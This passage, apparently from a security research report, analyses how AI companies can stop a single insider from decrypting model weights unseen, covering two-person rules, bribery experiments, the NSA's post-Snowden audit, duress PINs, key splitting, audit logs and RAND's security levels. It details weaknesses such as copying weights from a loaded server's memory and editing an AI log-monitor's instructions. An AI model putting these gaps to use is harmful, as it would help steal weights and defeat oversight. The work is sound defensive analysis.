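Without chat, both officials accepted the bribe 25% of the time, as expected if each accepted half the time and decided independently. Chatting hardly changed how often individuals accepted bribes but made the two officials much more likely to choose the same thing. The evidence is weak, however, because participants received snacks instead of money, the harm to society was a torn sheet of blank paper, and the statistical test appears to treat repeated decisions by the same people as independent.

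Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) got a more encouraging result by applying the principle to the people offering the bribe. Two potential bribers had to agree without communicating. The rule made no difference when they played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Horten points out that the two earlier experiments in which the principle failed, Schikora's and one by Frank and colleagues in China and Germany, both allowed communication. But the experiments also differed in which side had to agree, so communication may not fully explain the different results.

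Weisel and Shalvi (2015) studied joint lying in *The collaborative roots of corruption*. In the main version of their experiment, one person privately rolled a die and reported the number. A partner saw the report, then rolled another die and reported its number. If the reports matched, each person earned that number of euros. Otherwise, they earned nothing. The experiment had seven versions with 20 pairs in each, for a total of 280 people, and each pair played 20 rounds.

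Pairs in the main version reported matching numbers 81.5% of the time, compared with the 16.7% expected from honest players, and half of the second players reported a match in every round. A further 36 people who played both roles alone reported matches 55% of the time. When the second player got €1 regardless of the result, pairs reported matches about 42% of the time. Weisel and Shalvi repeated the main and fixed-pay versions in Britain, as part of an experiment with 236 people, and obtained similar results.

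A later replication, *The collaborative roots of corruption?* (Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues, 2017), stresses how much such results depend on context. *Collaborative dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined data from 10,923 participants and found more joint dishonesty in laboratories than in the field, and more when the dishonesty harmed no third party.

### How far the games apply to key administrators

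These percentages are not estimates of how many administrators would help steal model weights. Schikora's participants earned about €14 on average, and none risked prison or a career. The instructions also avoided mentioning corruption. Companies can vet their administrators, and an administrator would know that stealing the weights harms the employer. Leib and colleagues' findings suggest that both the real setting and the visible harm would reduce dishonesty.

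The games also left out the riskiest part of recruiting an accomplice, which is making the first approach. Both officials learned of the bribe from the experiment, so neither had to approach the other, and neither could report the other. An insider at a company has to approach someone who may report them to the security team.

The result of Schikora's game is still a reason not to assume that approvers decide independently. Suppose 5% of administrators would sell access to the weights. If two administrators decide independently, the chance that both would agree is 0.25%. If the second's chance of agreeing rises to 20% when a trusted partner asks, the chance for both is 1%, which is four times higher but still only a fifth of the risk with a single administrator. Adding a second approver would increase the risk, as in Schikora's game, only if working in pairs also made people more willing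 to initiate a sale.

The experiments suggest some simple precautions. An approver should not share a bonus with the person whose requests they review, since Weisel and Shalvi found less lying when one partner had nothing to gain from it. The approval system, not the requester, should choose the approver, and it should choose at random. If one of five approvers is careless or corrupt, an insider who can choose will pick that one every time, while a random choice would pick them only one time in five. The system also has to prevent the insider from withdrawing and resubmitting the request until it picks that approver.

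### The NSA's two-person rule after Snowden

A company's staff may also fail to follow a sound rule. Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii for the US National Security Agency (NSA), copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. The NSA responded with 40 security measures, including a rule requiring two people for access to data centres and machine rooms.

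The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examines seven of these measures. The auditors visited four sites, interviewed staff, read logs and tried to get into server racks.

| Measure | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| A new model for system administration | Implemented |
| An assessment of how many system administrators there were | Implemented |
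| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly implemented |
| Two-stage authentication for system administrators | Partly implemented |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effectively implemented |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effectively implemented |
| Fewer people allowed to transfer data on removable media | Not effectively implemented |

Staff followed consistent procedures for authorising entry to the data centres. But at three of the four sites, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina, the auditors found unlocked server racks inside. Anyone who had entered properly with a colleague could have opened a rack if the colleague looked away. The NSA also had no guidance on key management for these rooms, where "key" probably means a physical key.

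The NSA did not know how many people had privileged access before the leak. Its officials had kept a list in a spreadsheet, which they no longer had when the auditors asked for it. After the leak, the agency took privileged access away from some users and made them apply again, but the auditors found that the number of privileged users then rose steadily. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that the NSA cut the number of its system administrators, but the agency had treated its new starting figure as a reduction.

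In June 2015, the NSA told two congressional committees that it had completed 34 of the 40 measures. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, the agency had only partly completed some of the measures it reported as complete. The NSA replied that it had acted quickly because the risk was urgent, and that no set of measures could eliminate insider threats. This reply is a reasonable defence of the first few months, but the auditors visited about three years after the leak.

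The auditors did not choose the sites at random, and the published report is heavily redacted, so it cannot show how often two-person rules fail elsewhere. Still, few organisations have had a stronger reason to enforce such a rule. A company should therefore test its own rule as the auditors did, by asking an administrator to attempt each protected operation alone. It should repeat the test after every change to the approval system and have someone other than the system's administrators record the results.

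### Delay

A company can require a delay before approved changes take effect. During the delay, the owner of a stolen account may notice a request they never made, and an approver can check a confusing request on another computer. Someone who threatens an administrator has to keep up the threat for longer. If the company receives a court order, its lawyers have time to read it and perhaps contest it.

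The length of the wait matters less than whether anyone checks for bad requests during it. If there is a 10% chance each hour that somebody notices a bad request and cancels it, a four-hour wait stops 34% of such requests and a 24-hour wait stops 92%. If nobody outside the attacker's control is notified, even a week-long wait stops none of them.

The wait should apply to changes that allow more people to decrypt or that weaken the audit record. Disabling K should take effect immediately, because a company that discovers a theft in progress cannot wait. Removing an administrator is a harder case, because the company may need to do it at once, but an insider could use the same power to remove everyone who can cancel a request. At least some of the people who can cancel requests should therefore be removable only after a wait, and so should the waiting period itself.

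A delay does not help against someone who can already make a server decrypt data. Anyone who changes a server's code must therefore wait before the new code runs.

### Approvers in different places

If the approvers work in different cities, an attacker who uses physical threats has to act in several places at once. But distant approvers depend on screens and networks, which makes them easier to deceive. The Navy's two-person rule avoided this problem by requiring both people to see each other and the keys. Remote approvers need an independent way to talk, preferably by video with people they have met.

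Dispersion across countries can limit the reach of a court or a government. Under a k-of-n quorum, no country should contain k or more approvers. If there are m countries, this requires:

n ≤ m(k − 1)

A 3-of-5 quorum therefore needs approvers in at least three countries, for example two in each of two countries and one in the third. No single country can then block a legitimate operation either, because three approvers would have to refuse.

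Appointing approvers in different countries gives less protection if they all have the same employer. A court that cannot compel an approver abroad may still be able to order the company to instruct that person, and the company may face penalties if it doesn't. It is harder for a court to put this pressure on an approver employed by an independent organisation. Each additional country also exposes the company to another government, which may be more willing to threaten people than the one at home, so two carefully chosen countries can be better than five.

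### Duress signals and the right to refuse

A duress signal lets an approver appear to cooperate while secretly raising an alarm. For example, each approver might have a second PIN that produces the same message as the normal one but alerts a security team and prevents the change. The signal works best with a delay. If both PINs produce the message "accepted, effective in 24 hours", the attacker cannot tell from the screen which one the approver used.

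The alarm raised by a duress PIN must not appear in any log or message that the attacker can read, and a key administrator should not be able to switch it off. Attackers may also know that duress PINs exist and threaten to punish anyone who uses one. Approvers are in the best position to judge the danger, so they should not be required to use the PIN.

Duress PINs can also cause false alarms. Twenty approvers who each enter a PIN twice a week make about 2,000 entries a year. If they enter the duress PIN by mistake once in a thousand times, the company gets about two false alarms a year and perhaps no real one for decades. The duress PIN should therefore differ from the normal PIN in several digits, and the security team should treat every alarm as real until it has spoken to the approver in private.

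Approvers most need a right to refuse when the pressure comes from a manager. The company's rules should let any approver reject a request without penalty and without first explaining the decision to the requester. Refusals should go to someone outside the manager's chain of command. Otherwise, the manager can ask another subordinate, and nobody else will know that the first one objected.

Approvers who have the right to refuse a request may not use it. Every official in Schikora's two-person sessions had a veto, and corruption still increased. Leib suggests forgiving whistleblowers for their own part in the wrongdoing, which could help an approver who signed under pressure and regrets it the next day. A company can also send its approvers occasional fake requests that they should reject, and make sure that the system cannot carry them out. If most approvers sign these requests, the company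 learns before an attacker does that its second signature is a formality.

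## Whether one administrator can decrypt model weights unseen

Approvers can catch a bad request only if they have time to examine it, and a company that serves a model to the public loads the weights far too often for that. Suppose the company has 2,000 servers, each of which loads the model once a day, and two people must each spend two minutes on every request. The reviews would take 133 hours a day, which is full-time work for 17 people. Over a year, the approvers would see 730,000 nearly identical requests, any one of which could be a theft. If a power failure restarted all the servers at once, one pair of approvers would need 67 hours to clear the queue.

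Approving requests in batches, which would be quicker, amounts to setting a rule, such as one that lets every server with a certain program load the model until Friday. The company may as well ask people to approve the rule itself, carefully and infrequently, and let the key service apply it.

### Approving changes instead of decryptions

With attested workloads, the key service compares a fingerprint of each server's code with a list of accepted fingerprints and automatically releases the data key if it finds a match. People approve changes to the list, the key policy, the serving code and the audit settings. If the company makes ten such changes a week and two approvers each spend an hour on every change, approvals take 20 hours a week, compared with more than 900 if people approved every load.

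A new version of the serving code could reach the servers like this:

1. An engineer proposes the change and a colleague reviews it.
2. Two separately administered build systems turn the reviewed code into a program. If their results are identical, neither system has slipped in something of its own.
3. A quorum approves the program's fingerprint.
4. The company waits before the approval takes effect. RAND suggests at least 24 hours for changes to code that handles weights, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers cannot propose and approve a change overnight.
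5. The key service adds the fingerprint to its list, and servers running the program can decrypt unattended.

Reviewers have to look for code that exposes the weights indirectly, as well as code that copies them outright. RAND gives the example of a function that reads a single weight. Someone could call it repeatedly to get all of them. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe a subtler danger, in which a compromised machine combines several approved operations to leak data. They suggest checking that operations run in an approved order, or allowing only larger operations that reviewers have tested as a whole.

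A company must also prevent anyone from bypassing the approval. RAND mentions "force submit" features and direct access to the underlying files as bypasses to close.

### An argument in four premises

A company that works this way can argue that no single administrator can decrypt its weights unseen. The argument has four premises:

1. No one person can reach decryption.
2. No one person can silence the record.
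3. The approvers are independent.
4. Someone reads the record in time.

The premises support two lines of defence. If nobody can decrypt the weights alone and the approvers are independent, an attacker who controls only one administrator cannot decrypt them. If that defence fails, the theft should still be discovered as long as the audit record is intact and someone reads it attentively.

Independent approvers matter for both prevention and detection, because the same people usually approve changes to keys and to logging. Suppose prevention fails in 5% of serious attempts and detection in 20%. If the failures are unrelated, 1% of attempts succeed unseen. If there is also a 3% chance that the attacker controls something that defeats both, such as the login system behind every approver, the figure rises to about 4%, mostly because of that shared weakness.

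### Can one person reach decryption?

The company can test the first premise with the coverage condition, but only for the paths it knows about. As the Vault flaw of 2025 showed, there may be other, undiscovered paths.

It can, however, make sure that one flaw is not enough. RAND recommends independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. For the data key d, a company could build two such layers by splitting the key:

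d = d₁ ⊕ d₂

Here d₁ is random and ⊕ combines the two parts bit by bit, so neither part alone reveals anything about d. One key service protects d₁, and a second service, from another vendor and with different administrators, protects d₂. A server presents its attestation evidence to both services and combines the parts in its protected memory. An administrator who found an unknown way into one service would get only a random-looking number.

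Splitting the key makes the system less reliable, since a server can load the model only when both services work. If each is available 99.9% of the time, and they fail independently, both are available 99.8% of the time. That reduction seems acceptable for a very valuable model. Thiergart and colleagues similarly require network links between sites to use two encryption devices from different suppliers in series. Both key services would still trust the same serving code, though, so splitting the key does not reduce the need to review that code.

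### Can one person silence the record?

Retention locks and separate log accounts protect entries that have arrived. For its higher security levels, RAND recommends also sending the monitoring logs to an isolated network through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. An administrator on the sending side then has no connection through which to edit them. But a diode can't restore an entry that never reached it, and someone who controls the source of the log may be able to withhold the entry that records the decryption.

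A company can make it difficult for one administrator to decrypt weights unseen by numbering the HSM's log entries and comparing them with the deployment records of model loads. A theft then shows up as a decryption with no matching load or, if the thief removes the entry, as a gap in the numbers. This works only if no one person can change what the HSM logs or add false loads to the deployment records. As a related safeguard, Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous verification of attestation evidence with logs that reveal tampering.

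### Are the approvers independent?

No two employees of the same company are strictly independent of each other. They went through the same background checks and may sit in the same room. Thiergart and colleagues consider dual control particularly important because private companies cannot vet people as thoroughly as governments can. But weak vetting also undermines dual control, because a company that has hired one spy may have hired two. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough at the highest level of security.

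The administrators do not have to be perfectly independent of each other, because the attacker controls one and the company only has to make a second hard to compromise. An approver from an outside organisation would help most, and this is practical if the company makes only a few sensitive changes a month.

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires every operation on the weights to include at least one person from the most thoroughly vetted of five staff groups. The company rescreens this group every 13 months. The rule prevents people the company hardly knows from operating on the weights without someone from that group, but attackers can also infer from it whom to approach, and the group will probably be small. For its highest security level, RAND recommends bodyguards and counterintelligence support for people who handle sensitive material, partly to make them harder to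 threaten or extort.

### Does someone read the record in time?

Once the data key has been released, an alarm is too late to get it back, so a thief who already has an old copy of the encrypted file can use the key to decrypt the weights.

The company can gain time by guarding the encrypted file almost as closely as the decrypted weights. Suppose it keeps every copy, including backups, inside a network that lets out at most 1% of the file's size per day. A thief who obtained the data key would still need at least 100 days to remove the file, so a daily review of the log would be fast enough. The limit doesn't help with copies that left before it existed. If the company suspects such copies exist, it should encrypt future versions of the model under new keys and accept that it can protect the old version only by protecting its data key.

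Whoever reads the log also has to recognise the theft among thousands of routine entries. With attested workloads, an entry is routine only if it has an accepted fingerprint, a known server and a matching load. RAND recommends that a company be able to assign every communication to one of a few well-understood patterns and investigate any that don't fit. If such a rule wrongly flags 0.1% of 2,000 daily loads, staff get two false alarms a day and can look into both. At 1% they get 20 and will probably start to ignore them. Whoever reads the alarms should be able to disable the key immediately and should not report to the key administrators.

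### Four arrangements compared

The table gives the smallest number of people who could carry out each act. A quorum here means two people, including the requester, and the quorum requirement also applies to the owner of the cloud account. At the outside organisation in the last row, deleting anything takes two of its own staff.

| Arrangement | To decrypt | To silence the record | To do both | Trace after a theft by the fewest people |
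|---|---|---|---|---|
| One administrator with both powers | 1 | 1 | 1 | At most an entry for the logging change and whatever the provider records by default |
| Separate key and log administrators under one account owner | 1 | 1 | 1, the owner | Policy change and decryption if the key administrator acts; as little as in the first row if the owner does |
| The same, with a quorum on every change | 2 | 2 | 2 | At most an entry for the logging change, surviving copies of the approvals and the provider's default record |
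| The same, with an independently held record | 2 | 4 | 4 | Approvals, policy change and decryption, all in the outside copy |

Separating the two administrators only stops the key administrator from hiding a theft. The account owner can still take over either role. A company could easily go no further because its list of roles looks right.

The quorum is the first arrangement that prevents one person from decrypting the weights alone. But the same two people can approve both the key change and the logging change, so they can hide the decryption without anyone else's help. The company could require four people to do both, without involving an outside organisation, by appointing separate approvers for each kind of change. All four would still work for the same company, and an order from the chief executive might be enough to make them cooperate.

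With an independently held record, decryption still takes two people, but the theft is much harder to hide. Two dishonest approvers could cut off the outside copy before they decrypt. But if the company sends each approved change to the outside organisation before the change takes effect, that organisation will know who cut it off. It should treat a log that suddenly stops as an alarm.

The company may hesitate to give outsiders a log that reveals when its servers start and who administers them. It could send only hashes of the entries, which would prove tampering but could not restore a deleted entry. An encrypted copy of the full log is better if the company's auditors, and not its administrators, hold the key.

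### RAND's recommendations on insiders

RAND describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which adds to the one before. The measures that bear most directly on administrators are these:

| Level | Access to the weights and keys | Audit record |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Only relevant groups of employees have access | Who accessed the weights, and when |
| SL2 | Keys stay in a key management system, and access to sensitive assets requires a physical security key | All sensitive interactions, in a store that accepts new entries but no edits |
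| SL3 | Two people approve changes to sensitive code, and nobody has permanent access | People check samples and software looks for anomalies |
| SL4 | A key stays inside protected hardware that runs only audited, signed code | Hardware prevents edits, and unfamiliar events raise an alert |
| SL5 | Nobody works alone, and nobody can recover a lost key | No further logging measure specific to administrators |

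SL2 is not meant to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level; defence against them begins at SL3. A company at SL2 can have encrypted weights, a key service and a protected log and still be vulnerable to one dishonest key administrator.

At SL3, RAND would allow at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 to use an isolated network with direct access, and 20 to make copies. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Security staff must review sensitive actions before they take effect. RAND counts changes to configuration files that affect security as sensitive, so edits to a key policy or to the audit settings should qualify.

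SL4 would take away much of the key administrator's power. RAND recommends that the protected hardware generate the key that encrypts the weights and never release it, so an administrator would have no key policy to edit. But a new server's hardware would not have the key, so a company with thousands of servers would still need somebody to administer a way to transfer the weights. RAND lists copying the weights between the specialised devices it proposes at SL5 among the unsolved questions.

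The SL5 rule against recovering lost keys eliminates the role of recovery administrator, so a company that adopts the rule needs several copies of the weights, each encrypted with a different key.

These levels are based on expert judgment, not trials. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the measures in SL3 would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

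The answer also depends on which guidance a company follows. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a shorter guide, recommends encryption and role-based access for the weights of deployed models, but its measures for them don't include a two-person rule. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from a new set for research ideas.

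### Work towards the highest level

In 2024, RAND wrote that no one could yet achieve Security Level 5 (SL5), and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. It thanks Anthropic's deputy security chief, OpenAI's security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, among other contributors, but says this does not imply endorsement. Their involvement is not evidence that the three companies already follow the draft.

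The draft is stricter about key administrators than NIST's general catalogue, which lets each organisation choose which commands need two people. Thiergart and colleagues tell organisations to concentrate the two-person rule on operations involving the most sensitive models or the keys that protect them, and to enforce it by technical means, such as split knowledge.

The draft has no section on NIST's audit controls, because this first version covers only measures that take years to prepare. The group intends to build the full standard on existing government requirements. For now, a company could fully comply with the draft and still let one person change what the audit log records. The next version should add audit configuration changes to the list of operations that need two people.

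### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, a post from July 2023, recommended that nobody have permanent access to critical systems and that employees ask a coworker for temporary access, with a business reason. Two years later, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reported that the company had such a system for its model weights. An employee who needs access must:

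- log in with a physical security key;
- give a reason;
- get authorisation from a second person at the time of the request.

The access then expires automatically. Anthropic also reported central logging with automatic alerts, extra review of some code changes, and preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

This is a stronger public commitment than a general promise to restrict access, but it did not cover every insider. Anthropic's accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, says the protections mainly target sophisticated attackers without state backing. Anthropic considered "basic" insiders in scope but not "sophisticated" ones, meaning anyone who has permanent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them. The two-person system may well stop such people, but Anthropic did not claim that its protections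 as a whole would.

The definition of a basic insider fits key administrators poorly. Someone who has no access to these systems, and no right to request it, counts as a basic insider. But if that person can edit a policy to give themselves access, they are as dangerous as a sophisticated insider. A company that uses this distinction should classify staff by the permissions they could obtain, including those they could give themselves.

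Anthropic's description of the two-person system covers requests for access to the weights, but not whether one person can change a key policy or the settings of the log that records these requests. Anthropic also wrote that it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, and a single bypass open to one person can defeat a two-person rule.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving these protections. It also sets a goal, called "eyes on everything", of collecting logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for problems, including concerning behaviour by insiders. This could help with the fourth premise, since software can examine every entry. But anyone who can change the AI's instructions can make it overlook a theft, so those instructions need the same protection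 as the audit settings.

The policy's strictest language about insiders is in its recommendations for the whole industry. Once AI can automate AI research, Anthropic wants developers to show that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access could not use the models to cause catastrophic harm. It expects this to require controls or monitoring that restrict everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff. Such controls would clearly apply to an account owner. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own, and it describes goals such as "eyes on everything" as public targets, not hard commitments.

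Such policies can also change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place, and the company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. GovAI adds that laws such as the EU AI Act have built on such company frameworks. Lawmakers who borrow from them should check how each one defines an insider.

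### Evidence that the controls work

A published control is evidence of what a company intends, and a report that the control is in place is somewhat better, but neither shows that the control would stop a determined administrator. Anthropic cites outside audits of the design of its controls, several security certifications, penetration tests and exercises in which testers simulate attacks. These are good signs, but Anthropic gives no results for an administrator acting alone who tries to decrypt the weights and hide it.

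Outsiders have disputed whether Anthropic meets its own security standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic promised to resist corporate espionage teams and argues that these must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, such as audit logging and approval of access. Settling the dispute would require evidence of how well those controls work inside the partners' data centres, which a policy document cannot provide.

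At SL3, RAND recommends giving outside testers employee credentials so that they can imitate insiders. A company could give a tester one key administrator's account and the task of decrypting a dummy model, then repeat the test with a log administrator's account and an account owner's. It could keep the methods private and publish the number of attempts, the number that succeeded and the time until someone noticed. Outsiders would learn more from these results than from a list of controls.

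A reasonable objection to publishing even this much is that a poor result would invite attacks. The company could fix the weaknesses first, or show the results only to an independent reviewer. Anthropic's current policy provides for outside review of its risk reports, and that review could cover a test of this kind.

### Servers that already hold the weights

Someone who controls a server that has already loaded the model can copy the decrypted weights from its memory without a key administrator. This requires no further key release, so the key service's log shows nothing unusual. Even if all four premises are true, a thief could copy the weights this way from one of 2,000 servers.

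Attested hardware is supposed to keep memory private even from the people who run the machine, but current products fall short of what SL5 would require. Thiergart and colleagues write that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell processors depends on a protected area of the server's main processor, and that commercial vendors do not promise protection against physical attacks. They want AI processors that can block access from the rest of the machine on their own, and warn that such features take years to develop.

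The other main defence is to limit how much data can leave, but this is hard to apply to a public service. RAND's example for SL4 is a hardware-enforced limit of 5% of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is about 1.6 kilobytes per second, or about 400 tokens (the small pieces of text a model produces) at four bytes each, shared by everything behind the boundary. A service that produced a million tokens per second would send out a terabyte of text in about three days.

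Some of RAND's experts called such limits ineffective or very harmful to legitimate use, and calculations for a large public service support that view. The limits suit a model that a company uses mainly for its own research. Thiergart and colleagues address that case, and suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning or summarising results before release.

A public service has to control the form of its output as well as the amount. For SL4, RAND recommends simple, specialised hardware at the boundary that accepts only requests to run the model and, if necessary, to train it. A thief would then have to disguise the weights as ordinary answers. The company should also require a second person's approval before anyone logs in to a server that holds the weights. Thiergart and colleagues would also forbid interactive programming on any system with direct access to them.
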